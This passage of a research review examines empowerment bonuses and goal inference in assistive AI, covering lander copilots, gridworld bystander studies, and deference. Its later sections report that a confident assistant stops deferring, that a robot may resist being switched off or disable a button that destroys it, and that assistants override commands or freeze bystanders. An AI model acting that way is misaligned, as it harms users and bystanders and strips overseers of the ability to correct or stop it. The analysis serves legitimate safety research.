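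| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Inactive | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The noisy pilot showed the largest gain, but the copilot without the bonus had made that pilot perform worse than it did alone, so a better baseline might have narrowed the gap. In earlier experiments by Reddy and colleagues, a copilot without an empowerment bonus raised a similar noisy pilot's success rate from 15% to 24%. This comparison is only rough because the experiments differ in other ways.

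The bonus made almost no difference to the laggy pilot, which the ordinary copilot already helped a lot. The sensor pilot's results show how weak the implicit inference was. Although this pilot's commands always point towards the landing site, it landed successfully less than 3% of the time when the copilot had no bonus.

The simulations may also favour the bonus because of how Du and colleagues chose its coefficient. They tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the best one, 0.001, while the baseline had no equivalent setting to tune. This is less of a concern in the user study, where they reused that value.

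### Results with people

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 played 25 practice games and then 50 games with each copilot. The order varied between participants, and nobody knew how the copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the laggy pilot and kept training as the person played.

People landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, with standard deviations of 9 and 7 percentage points. A paired t-test gave p < 0.0001, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

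The bonus helped people a lot after training with the laggy pilot, even though it had not helped the laggy pilot itself. People probably make other kinds of mistakes besides reacting slowly.

Du and colleagues do not report how well the participants landed without a copilot, so we don't know how much either version helped. A reviewer doubted that 50 games were enough for the copilots to learn anything from a new person. The study did not compare the copilots before and after those games, so the difference between the two versions may come mostly from what they learned with the simulated pilot.

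Participants also answered seven questions about each copilot on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Du and colleagues multiplied each p-value by seven, a Bonferroni correction, because some differences can look significant by chance when a survey asks several questions.

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
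| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It did not provide enough assistance | 3.0 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

After the correction, the difference in how much easier the copilot made the task was still significant, but the differences in control and perceived performance were not. The study shows that people landed more often with the bonus, but it doesn't show that they felt more in control, which an empowerment bonus should improve.

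Participants also answered two questions about whether they preferred the copilot with the bonus and whether they were more successful with it. Answers averaged 4.9, where 4 is neutral, with a spread of 2 points. The most common answer was 7, so many people strongly favoured this copilot while others disagreed.

### Why did a large bonus stop the craft from landing?

Raising the coefficient made the copilot do more to keep the craft stable, but when the coefficient was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Du and colleagues do not give success rates for the other coefficients, so it isn't clear how wide the useful range is.

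Hovering makes sense given how the bonus works. Random commands can take the craft to many different places from high above the ground, but simulated flights that start close to the ground tend to end near each other, so the variance is lower. Landing also ends the game, which stops any further bonus.

For example, suppose a landing is worth 100 points, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, and the variance while hovering is 10. With a coefficient c, hovering indefinitely earns about c × 10 / 0.01, or 1,000c points. At c = 0.001 that is 1 point, so landing is far better. Once c exceeds 0.1, hovering earns more than landing immediately.

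The best coefficient also depends on the units. If the program measured position in units one-tenth the size, the variance would be 100 times larger, and the coefficient would have to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. A coefficient of 0.001 therefore doesn't mean that empowerment was a thousandth as important as landing.

The proxy also doesn't account for whether the copilot will carry out the player's commands. It only measures where random commands could take the craft, so a copilot that hovers and overrides every command can still get the full bonus. Because effective empowerment would be zero in that case, a bonus based on it might discourage this failure, but nobody has tested this in the lander.

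A weight that followed the goal posterior could help in a different way. The bonus would fade as the craft approached the flags and the landing site became clearer, so the copilot would have less reason to hover. But the craft also needs to be steady when it touches down, and the bonus might fade too early to help with that. An experiment with a fixed weight can't show which effect would matter more.

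### Did the bonus keep options open or just steady the craft?

Participants said that the copilot with the bonus generally made the craft more stable but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most could adapt to this because a slower, steadier craft was easier to steer to the flags. Du and colleagues see the stability as a benefit of empowerment, since it emerged without a designer specifying it.

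However, a designer can also build stability into the reward directly. Reddy and colleagues penalise their copilot for speed and tilt, because both are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. Some users complained that it stabilised the craft too aggressively and slowed the descent, much as a large empowerment bonus does. When Du and colleagues describe their own copilots, they mention a reward for landing but no such penalty. If the baseline had no penalty, the bonus may have helped mainly by rewarding steady flight.

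Other lander copilots also work without an empowerment term. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) describes one that improved landing performance by making small corrections to the pilot's commands to satisfy constraints that don't depend on the goal. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes a copilot that intervenes only when the person's command is worse than its own for every possible goal. Either would be a useful comparison for the empowerment bonus.

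The results for the inactive pilot also suggest that steadiness explains part of the gain. This pilot gives no clue about the site and doesn't use the options the copilot keeps open, yet the bonus raised its success rate from 5.9% to 9.7%, so the copilot must have become better at flying the craft. This result doesn't show how much of the noisy pilot's much larger gain also came from better flying.

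Another possible explanation is that the bonus helped the copilot learn faster. The bonus gives feedback at every step, while a reward that comes only at the end of a game gives little guidance about individual commands. Du and colleagues expected the bonus to produce a useful assistant sooner. The baseline might have caught up if it had trained for more than 500 games.

The study also didn't test a copilot that explicitly infers the pilot's goal, although Reddy and colleagues had already built one for the same game. With the simulated laggy pilot, that copilot did better than one that had to interpret the raw commands. Du and colleagues therefore showed that a small bonus can help an assistant whose goal inference is implicit and weak. An assistant with a good posterior over the person's goals might gain much less.

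### Does it help to let the posterior set the balance?

*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on this question, although its helper has no empowerment term. The study simulates a person in a gridworld who has to find keys and unlock doors to reach one of two to six possible goals. A helper that can pass through walls fetches keys and opens doors for the person. It uses a simple form of expected-cost assistance, choosing the key or door that should save the person the most steps given its beliefs about the goal.

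Shen and colleagues compared this helper with versions that used other beliefs about the person's goal. One gave every goal equal weight throughout. Two others started with equal weights and then committed permanently to the likeliest goal, either after six observed actions or once its probability passed a threshold. They also compared it with a simpler helper that carried the nearest key to the nearest door.

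| Helper | Steps saved, all puzzles | Steps saved, two goals | Steps saved, five goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights goals by current belief | 13.71 | 14.42 | 15.88 |
| Commits at a threshold | 12.03 | 14.53 | 12.75 |
| Equal weights throughout | 10.14 | 13.29 | 11.06 |
| Commits after six actions | 9.93 | 11.44 | 9.81 |
| Nearest key and door | 4.13 | 1.86 | 5.63 |

The helper with equal weights is the closest to a fallback, because it favours doors that are useful for many goals. It achieved about three-quarters of the belief-weighted helper's savings without learning anything about the person's goal. Using the posterior increased the savings, and adjusting gradually worked better overall than switching suddenly.

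However, the threshold was very low, only 0.05 above the probability each goal would have if all were equally likely. With two goals, the helper committed at 0.55. A higher threshold, or letting the helper reverse its commitment, might have made the switch more competitive.

Early commitment was also risky when the simulated person behaved less predictably. When 10% of the person's moves were random, they needed 51.3 steps with the threshold helper, 49.7 with equal weights and 47.3 with belief weighting. Inferring the goal and committing to it was therefore worse than not inferring it. The threshold helper also did worse than equal weights when 20%, 30% or 50% of moves were random, but at 40% it did better than equal weights and slightly better than belief weighting.

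These results support letting the posterior influence how an assistant helps, but the helper with the best average is not a hybrid. Its fallback covers only the listed goals, and the true goal was always on the list. The study can't show whether an empowerment bonus would add anything, particularly when the true goal is missing from the list.

The missing experiment would compare four assistants on the same task: one that plans with an explicit goal posterior, one that maximises empowerment, one that combines the two with the best fixed weight, and one that combines them but adjusts the weight as the posterior changes. The fixed-weight assistant is needed to tell whether the fourth does well because it reduces the bonus as the goal becomes clear, or simply because it has a bonus.

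## What does the empowerment term get wrong while it leads?

While the person's goal is unclear and the empowerment bonus has most of the weight, the bonus can work against that person and can also harm people the assistant isn't assigned to help.

### Goals that cost options

When a reviewer asked what would mislead their method, Du and colleagues gave the example of a destination inside a tunnel, which the person can reach only by going somewhere with fewer options.

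Suppose a person wants to reach the far end of a dead-end tunnel, five cells long, that is cut into a straight wall with open ground in front. At the far end, they can reach six cells within five steps, counting their own, so their empowerment is 2.58 bits. If the assistant pushes a block into the entrance, the person has to wait in front of it, where they can reach 36 cells within five steps, which is 5.17 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore does better by keeping the person out of the tunnel.

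Looking further ahead would solve this. If the assistant counted enough steps for the person to walk out and cross the whole grid, the person would have as many options in the tunnel as anywhere else, and a block in the entrance would only reduce the number of cells they could reach. But longer horizons need more computation, and they don't help with irreversible choices.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family deciding to have a child, which leaves them with far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant should not get in the way of that decision, but one that maximises empowerment might, and the paper describes such conflicts as perhaps the main risk of the approach. The size of the loss depends partly on what the designer counts, since a child also brings possibilities that a list of holiday destinations leaves out. But people often give up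 options on purpose, and some of those choices would lower even a more complete count. Landing a spacecraft is a simpler example of such a choice, as the hovering copilot showed.

In a hybrid, the person's movement may correct the mistake. Each step towards the tunnel makes a goal inside it more probable, so the bonus loses weight and the assistant has a reason to move the block. This works only if the list of possible goals includes one in the tunnel and the assistant can still undo what it did.

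### Control that serves no goal

An empowerment bonus can also favour control over things the person doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person stands in a hub with four rooms and seven switches within reach. The person wants to enter one of the rooms, and the switches don't affect any of the four possible goals. The assistant can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or open the doors and disable the switches. The person then has three steps.

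With working switches, the person has eight choices at each step, because they can flip any one of the seven or leave them all alone. Over three steps that makes 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. With open doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person can't reach any of their goals.

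These figures count whole sequences of states, so entering a room at the first step counts separately from entering it at the third. Counting only the final states gives the same ranking, because the person could leave the switches in 64 settings (6 bits) but could end up in only five places (2.32 bits).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the problem arises even with just one more switch than there are goals, however many steps the person has, and that the gap grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases. Their choice between doors and switches is artificial, but most real settings contain far more details than people have goals. For instance, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is.

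A hybrid would make the same mistake at first. Suppose that opening the doors counts as full progress towards every goal, that choosing the switches counts as none, and that one bit of empowerment is worth as much as full progress. The hybrid then chooses the switches whenever the mixing weight is above 0.16. If the weight follows the entropy of the posterior, the assistant has to be about 96% sure of one room, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the others, before it opens the doors. An assistant without a bonus would open them immediately, because that helps with all four goals.

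The mistake can also block the evidence that would correct it. While the doors are locked, the person's attempts to enter a room change nothing, so an assistant that sees only the resulting states learns nothing about the goal. Its posterior over goals stays flat, so the bonus keeps its full weight. An assistant that can see which door the person is trying would recover.

Effective empowerment avoids this particular error. Someone who only wants to enter a room never touches the switches, so their actions have no influence while the doors are locked. When the doors are open, their choice among the four rooms carries 2 bits of information if each room is equally likely.

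But effective empowerment still doesn't measure whether people get what they want. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an interface has a 90% chance of delivering whichever of two goals a person pursues, and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. If someone swaps the two outcomes, nobody gets the right one. Yet an observer can learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the outcome both before and after the swap. If the person always uses one fixed action for each goal, their effective empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits. A person who noticed the swap could adapt, but someone who used the interface only once would have no chance to.

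### Would it be better to count attainable goals?

Individual power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose, could replace empowerment as the fallback term:

I = log2 Σ_g C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, reduced for delay. If they can attain any of k goals immediately and for certain, I is log2 k. In the example with the switches, I is 2 bits when the doors are open. Locking the doors makes C zero for every room, so I falls to minus infinity, however many switches there are. Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite values by requiring that the current state always fulfil at least one possible goal, which keeps I at zero or above.

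They derive the formula from axioms. For example, adding a goal the person can't attain must leave the score unchanged, and moving some probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise it. The second axiom makes the exponent ζ greater than 1, and they suggest a value of 2.

That preference for reliability can make individual power favour the worse option. In the earlier example with three rooms, the person could either always reach two of them, or reach any of the three 70% of the time. The second layout gives the person a better chance of success. But with ζ = 2, the first scores 1 bit and the second 0.56 bits, so individual power favours the first, as empowerment did. With ζ = 1, the second layout would score higher.

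Individual power also accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose a noisily rational person chooses from a menu in which each option leads to a different outcome. As the menu grows, empowerment always rises, but individual power rises and then falls because the person becomes less likely to pick the option they want. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. A menu of 100 options would give the person 6.64 bits of empowerment, but they would pick the one they want only 7% of the time.

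A robot that maximises individual power sometimes asks for confirmation because it accounts for the person's mistakes. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, one confirmation raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly. Ordinary empowerment doesn't account for such errors, so it gives the robot no reason to ask.

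These advantages require a family of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. The designer doesn't have to specify which goal the person has now, so the family can be much broader than the list of goals in a typical goal-inference system. But a very broad family brings back the problem with the switches. If every combination of location and switch settings is a possible goal, and the person could pursue each one perfectly, individual power without a penalty for delay is again 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors. Individual power therefore improves on empowerment only if the designer can say which outcomes people might want.

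A narrow family of goals causes the opposite problem, because a goal outside it adds nothing to the score. Heitzig and Potham also warn that an AI system could end up with "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets, which would make people appear more powerful than they are. An inaccurate model of the person could have the same effect, for instance if it represented them as able to operate a machine they don't understand.

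The measure can also create an incentive for the robot to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham predict that in most cases their robot would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that individual power or empowerment is a safe objective by itself.

Heitzig and Potham suggest combining individual power with goal inference by weighting each goal in the sum by its current probability. While the goals are equally likely, the assistant supports every goal in the family, and as one becomes likelier, it concentrates on that one. However, this may add little to an assistant that already plans for several goals, because with ζ = 1 the measure ranks situations by the person's expected success, apart from the reduction for delay. Heitzig and Potham did not test the combination.

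### What happens to bystanders?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also raises the question of whose empowerment an assistant should increase. In a study first posted in November 2025, Yang and colleagues compared empowerment and goal-based assistants in a set of gridworlds they call Disempower-Grid. They measured what a bystander can lose when the assistant helps only the user.

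The user and the bystander each walk to a goal cell, with boxes and walls in the way. When one of them arrives, their goal moves to another cell at random. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment over each 50-step episode and compared it with what it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, with 100 layouts for each level of assistant capability.

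| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The original table's caption labels these as rates for the user, but the text and definitions show that they are for the bystander.

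According to the appendix, the assistant trained to help with the user's goal could observe that goal. The "goal inference" column therefore shows how an assistant behaves when it is certain of the right goal. That assistant's effects on the bystander did not come from mistaken guesses about the user.

These rates don't show how often bystanders would lose influence in ordinary settings. The program that generated the layouts started the user in places where boxes could trap them and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user needed help and the bystander mostly didn't. A layout also counts toward the rate no matter how small the bystander's loss is.

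The researchers looked at the layouts where bystanders lost the most to see how the harm came about. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened under empowerment but not under goal inference, perhaps because an assistant that knows where the user is going has less reason to stop somewhere else. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. The bystander lost more under goal inference, because opening the corner didn't help the user reach their goal. The empowerment assistant had some reason to open it, since that would give the user one more place to go.

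Greater capability sometimes reduced the harm to bystanders. They lost influence in 56% of layouts when the empowerment assistant had to stand beside a box to move it, but in only 31% when it could move any box from a distance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that harms the bystander.

### Why did freezing have such different effects?

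The assistant trained on the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it did this to stop the bystander from interfering with the user's goal. When they calculated the user's empowerment, they assumed that the bystander moved at random. They think the empowerment assistant therefore already allowed for the bystander's movements and had less reason to prevent them.

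If that explanation is right, the low rate under empowerment depends on how the researchers estimated empowerment. Their estimate covers three steps and assumes that everyone moves at random after the user's first action. A more accurate model might predict that the bystander was about to block the user's path, which would give the assistant a reason to freeze the bystander.

The comparison with a random assistant may also make the empowerment assistant look better here. A random assistant will sometimes freeze the bystander, so the bystander has less influence to lose. This could help explain why the rate of loss with freezing was no higher than without it (27% against 31%), although a difference that small could be chance. It can't explain the 96% under goal inference, since a lower baseline makes a loss less likely.

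### Can the bonus include the bystander?

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise joint empowerment, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of these layouts, a far higher rate than in the main experiment.

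In those 106 layouts, joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs less often. Equal weights are only one choice, and the researchers note that there is no obvious way to decide whose influence should count for more. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which would be hard in a public place.

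Nobody has measured how a hybrid affects bystanders, but the main experiment suggests that its side effects would change as the weight on its empowerment bonus changes. If a hybrid acts like the empowerment assistant at first and like the goal-directed one once it is sure of the goal, a hybrid that can freeze people would become much more likely to disempower a bystander as its bonus fades. The change might be small for one that can only push boxes. Disempowerment rates at intermediate weights might not fall between the two measured rates, so a designer would have to test the hybrid at several stages of an interaction.

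Including bystanders' empowerment in the bonus would protect them mainly while the user's goal was unclear, because the whole bonus would fade as the assistant became sure of the goal. To keep protecting them afterwards, the designer would have to give their empowerment a separate weight that doesn't fade.

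## What goes wrong when the assistant is sure of the wrong goal?

Suppose the person in the example with A and B actually wants a third cell, C, which is not on the assistant's list. C lies in the same direction as A, so each of the person's first steps is still four times as likely if they want A as if they want B. Over three steps, the probability of A rises to 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98, and the entropy weight falls to 0.72, 0.32 and 0.11. After the second step, the assistant chooses action X, which pushes the block onto C.

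The formula gives the same result for this person as for someone who wants A, because the list, the prior, the model of the person and the steps are the same in both cases. Any other weight computed from the posterior would have the same problem.

The posterior also doesn't show how badly the listed goals explain the steps. If a step has a probability of 0.4 under goal A and 0.1 under goal B, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It rises by the same amount if the probabilities are 0.004 and 0.001, although neither goal explains the step well. Zurek and colleagues say this is why their simulated robot became certain of a goal the user didn't have.

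### How does a posterior become confidently wrong?

A missing goal can cause the same problem on a real robot arm. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a person who steered an arm to open a drawer when the robot's list of possible goals contained only a notepad and a tape measure. The notepad was next to the drawer, so the robot at first moved the right way, but it gradually became convinced that the person wanted the notepad. When the person steered the arm towards the drawer, the robot resisted and the arm got stuck. This single illustrative case doesn't show how often such deadlocks happen.

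Even when the true goal is on its list, the assistant can also favor a wrong one because its model of how people act is wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a limit on what the robot can learn in the stacking game where a person wants either a wide or a tall shape. If the robot starts with probability b that the person wants the wide shape, seeing them put a block at the side can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however reliably they act.

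If b is below one third, the limit is below one half, and the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does. If b is 0.05, the limit is 0.095, so the robot ends up at least 90% sure of the wrong shape.

Ordinary habits can mislead an assistant in a similar way. Jonnavittula and Losey note that some people move straight towards a cup while others take a longer route to avoid obstacles. If the assistant expects straight lines, someone who wants goal B but goes around an obstacle on goal A's side seems to want A.

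A wrong assumption about how reliably people act is sometimes harmless. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove this for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from their orders. If the robot acts on the preferences that best explain those orders, its actions are the same whatever level of reliability it assumes. The proof covers a simplified game in which one decision doesn't affect the next. The result wouldn't apply to a hybrid assistant, because the assumed reliability changes how sharp its posterior is and therefore how quickly the bonus fades.

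An assistant can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence several times. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps treats each step as a separate decision, but people often choose a direction once and keep walking. If the three steps in the example reflect one decision, they should count as one piece of evidence. The probability of A would then be 0.80 instead of 0.98, the weight would be 0.72 instead of 0.11, and the assistant would still choose Y.

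The error grows with the number of observations. Suppose a robot updates its posterior twice a second and each observation is 1.2 times as likely under A as under B. After ten seconds, the probability of A is 0.97. If the designer doubles the update rate without adjusting the model, the probability rises to 0.999, even though the person has done nothing more.

The posterior can also be out of date. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, point out that most research on goal inference assumes that the person's goal stays the same. In their example, a robot is helping a mason lay bricks when it starts to rain, and the crew moves indoors to fit drywall. More mortar is now a hindrance, but the site is too noisy for anyone to tell the robot. Some changes are harder to spot because the old and new goals share actions. If a cook switches from a salad to a stew, chopping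 vegetables still looks like evidence for the salad.

An assistant that assumes a person's goal never changes can get "stuck" on the first one, as Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) put it in *GUIDER 2.0*. In the example, if a person takes three steps towards A and then decides on B, they have to take three steps the other way just to bring the probability of A back to 0.5. If the assistant allowed a 5% chance of a change of goal before each step, two steps the other way would bring that probability down to 0.40. However, when the goal hasn't changed, the assistant would then choose X one step later. Contreras and colleagues also warn that if a robot infers a change too quickly, its help can switch back and forth between two goals.

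### What happens after the assistant acts?

Once the block is on C, the assistant has little incentive to move it. Suppose moving it would undo all the progress towards A. After the person's second step, the assistant would move the block only if this raised the person's empowerment by at least 2 bits, as much as going from one possible outcome to four. If the assistant had seen a third step before pushing the block, the required gain would be 7.6 bits.

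The person may also stop giving evidence about their goal. In Du and colleagues' grid, simulated people whose goal was under a block waited beside it, and this situation inspired the fallback. Switching to empowerment could free them, but an assistant with an entropy weight wouldn't switch if their waiting didn't change its posterior.

The person's resistance doesn't necessarily help either, because a noisily rational model can explain any protest as a mistake. If the model gives pushing against the block a probability of 0.01 whether the person wants A or B, no number of pushes will change the posterior. If they walk away from A instead, the assistant becomes more confident in B. Four steps back would take the probability of A from 0.94 to 0.06, leaving the assistant almost sure of another wrong goal.

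People may also notice the mistake too late. Liu and colleagues observe that in shared autonomy, users can't tell that a robot has misunderstood them until its movement diverges a lot from what they want. They then have to make large corrections. With a robot arm, this mostly takes extra time and effort. In the example, the first visible sign of the mistake is the block landing on C, and if the person can't move the block, they can't correct the mistake.

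Zurek and colleagues measured the harm done by wrong help. Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm, either to a goal that wasn't on the robot's list or to pour from a cup. With conventional assistance, they pressed more keys and strayed further from the intended path than with a system that gave them back control. The system that gave back control performed about as well as no assistance, so the conventional help was probably worse than none. In the pouring task, the conventional help pulled people to the wrong place and stopped them from pouring. Its confidence depended on the distance to the predicted goal, so the study shows the harm of confident help but doesn't test an entropy weight.

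### Why do confident assistants stop deferring?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies deference, or when a robot should let a person overrule it. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and let the person stop it, or switch itself off. Its goal is whatever the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for their decision, because they will stop it only when the action would be bad for them.

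The incentive to wait shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. Suppose doing X is worth 1 if the person wants A and −1 if they don't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows how much better the assistant expects it to be to propose X than to do it immediately.

| Steps seen | Probability of A | Person always decides correctly | Person is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
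| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

In this example, the assistant defers only while it considers itself less reliable than the person. After the third step, it is 98% sure, so it expects a 95% reliable person to do more harm than good by intervening. If the person wants C, they would stop X 95% of the time, but the assistant no longer gives them the chance.

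Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of a person's preferences has no reason to defer unless the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people make mistakes, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch because the goal is clear and the child is unreliable. But a robot with a wrong list of possible goals can be just as certain.

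In a model by Milli and colleagues, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it or do what it estimates the person would prefer. As a robot with a correct model learned more, it obeyed less and did better than one that followed every order. Eventually it overruled only the person's mistakes.

When the robot's model left out properties of an action that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included extra, irrelevant properties, the robot obeyed more than it did with the correct model and still did better than one that followed every order. These were simulations with randomly generated preferences, so the effects may differ in size for real assistants. But they show that you can't tell from falling obedience whether the robot has learned the right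 thing, because obedience can fall either way.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty doesn't ensure deference either. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which turns the −50 into 54.

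A faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders and however uncertain it is about which case applies, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever they do. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot expects to gain by carrying on.

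Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours making AI systems uncertain about human preferences. An uncertain AI might let people switch it off because they know something it doesn't. But it could also learn that information by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that expects to reach that point may resist being switched off now so that it can act on what it learns later.

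One reply is that an AI whose prior includes people's true preferences would be right to carry on once it had learned them. On this view, the problem is a wrong prior, and deference isn't a separate issue. This diagnosis seems correct, but it does little to help a designer who can't be sure the prior is right. In the example, an assistant that had learned everything it could from the three steps would still block C.

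An empowerment bonus could avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on evidence about the person's goal, so it wouldn't disappear however long the assistant watched. A designer who ties the bonus's weight to the posterior gives up that advantage.

### Would a broader prior help?

Suppose the designer adds C to the list, with priors of 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C. The first three steps are equally likely under A and C, so they make B very unlikely but don't help distinguish A from C. The probabilities become 0.81 for A, 0.18 for C and 0.01 for B, and the entropy weight is 0.49 instead of 0.11. If blocking C counts as −1 and Y gives 0.2 progress towards every goal, the assistant chooses Y and doesn't block C.

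If the person wants A, the longer list delays the assistant's help. Suppose the routes separate at the fourth step, and the person takes a step that is four times as likely if they want A as if they want B or C. The assistant then chooses X, two steps later than it would with the shorter list. If the routes don't separate until the person is almost at A, the help may come too late to be useful.

In this example, C also needs a prior of at least about 0.04 to change the assistant's choice after three steps. If the designer spreads the 0.10 over all 23 other cells in a 25-cell grid, and only C lies in the same direction as A, C's prior is less than 0.01. The weight is then only 0.05, and the assistant blocks C. The designer could prevent this by treating the blocking of any cell as a much larger loss, but the assistant would then be more cautious about moving blocks at all.

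Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot's model too many features rather than too few because, in their simulations, a robot with extra features still eventually reached the best possible performance. That makes a broader prior the easiest remedy when the designer can anticipate roughly what is missing. Carey doubts that a broader prior can cover everything, because the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

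### What about a minimum weight that never reaches zero?

A minimum weight would keep some of the bonus even when the assistant was certain. To protect C in the original example, it would have to be large enough for Y to score higher than X:

| Steps seen | Probability of A | Entropy weight | Smallest weight at which Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
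| 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Certain of A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

With the posterior after three steps, X has 0.785 more expected progress than Y and 1.5 bits less empowerment. Y therefore wins when 1.5w is greater than 0.785(1 − w), which puts the exact threshold at w = 0.343. A minimum w of 0.345 would protect C at the third step but allow X at the fourth. A minimum of 0.35 would rule out X permanently.

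Someone who wants A then gets 0.2 of the help they need instead of all of it, however clear their goal becomes. No minimum can permanently protect someone who wants C and still let the assistant choose X for someone who wants A, because the assistant can't tell the two people apart.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the goal is C and how much harm the block does. If blocking C counts as −1, Y does better on average only if people who take these steps want C more than 40% of the time. If it counts as −10, the threshold drops to about 7%. A large permanent bonus therefore makes sense mainly when a mistake would do much more harm than the help would do good.

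The right minimum weight also varies between situations. If X removed only C from 24 reachable cells, it would reduce the person's empowerment by 0.06 bits instead of 1, and the minimum would have to be at least 0.58. In the earlier example with switches and doors, any weight above 0.16 makes the assistant lock the doors. A minimum of 0.35 would make that mistake permanent, because the assistant would keep the doors locked even when it knew which room the person wanted.

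Milli and colleagues proposed the closest studied equivalent, in which the robot mixes obedience with its own choices. Early on, it follows orders either with some probability or for a fixed number of rounds. The probability of obeying falls to zero, so a robot with a good model eventually performs as well as possible. But this also means that the mixing alone gives no lasting protection to someone whose robot has a bad model.

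Milli and colleagues therefore add a check that keeps the robot obedient if its model explains the person's early orders poorly. Carey describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It watches the person repeatedly choose the good one, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then repeatedly carries out the bad one.

### Could the assistant avoid actions it can't undo?

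The designer could limit the damage directly by requiring the assistant to get the person's approval before doing anything the person can't undo, however sure the assistant is of their goal. If the person can't move blocks, this rule covers X.

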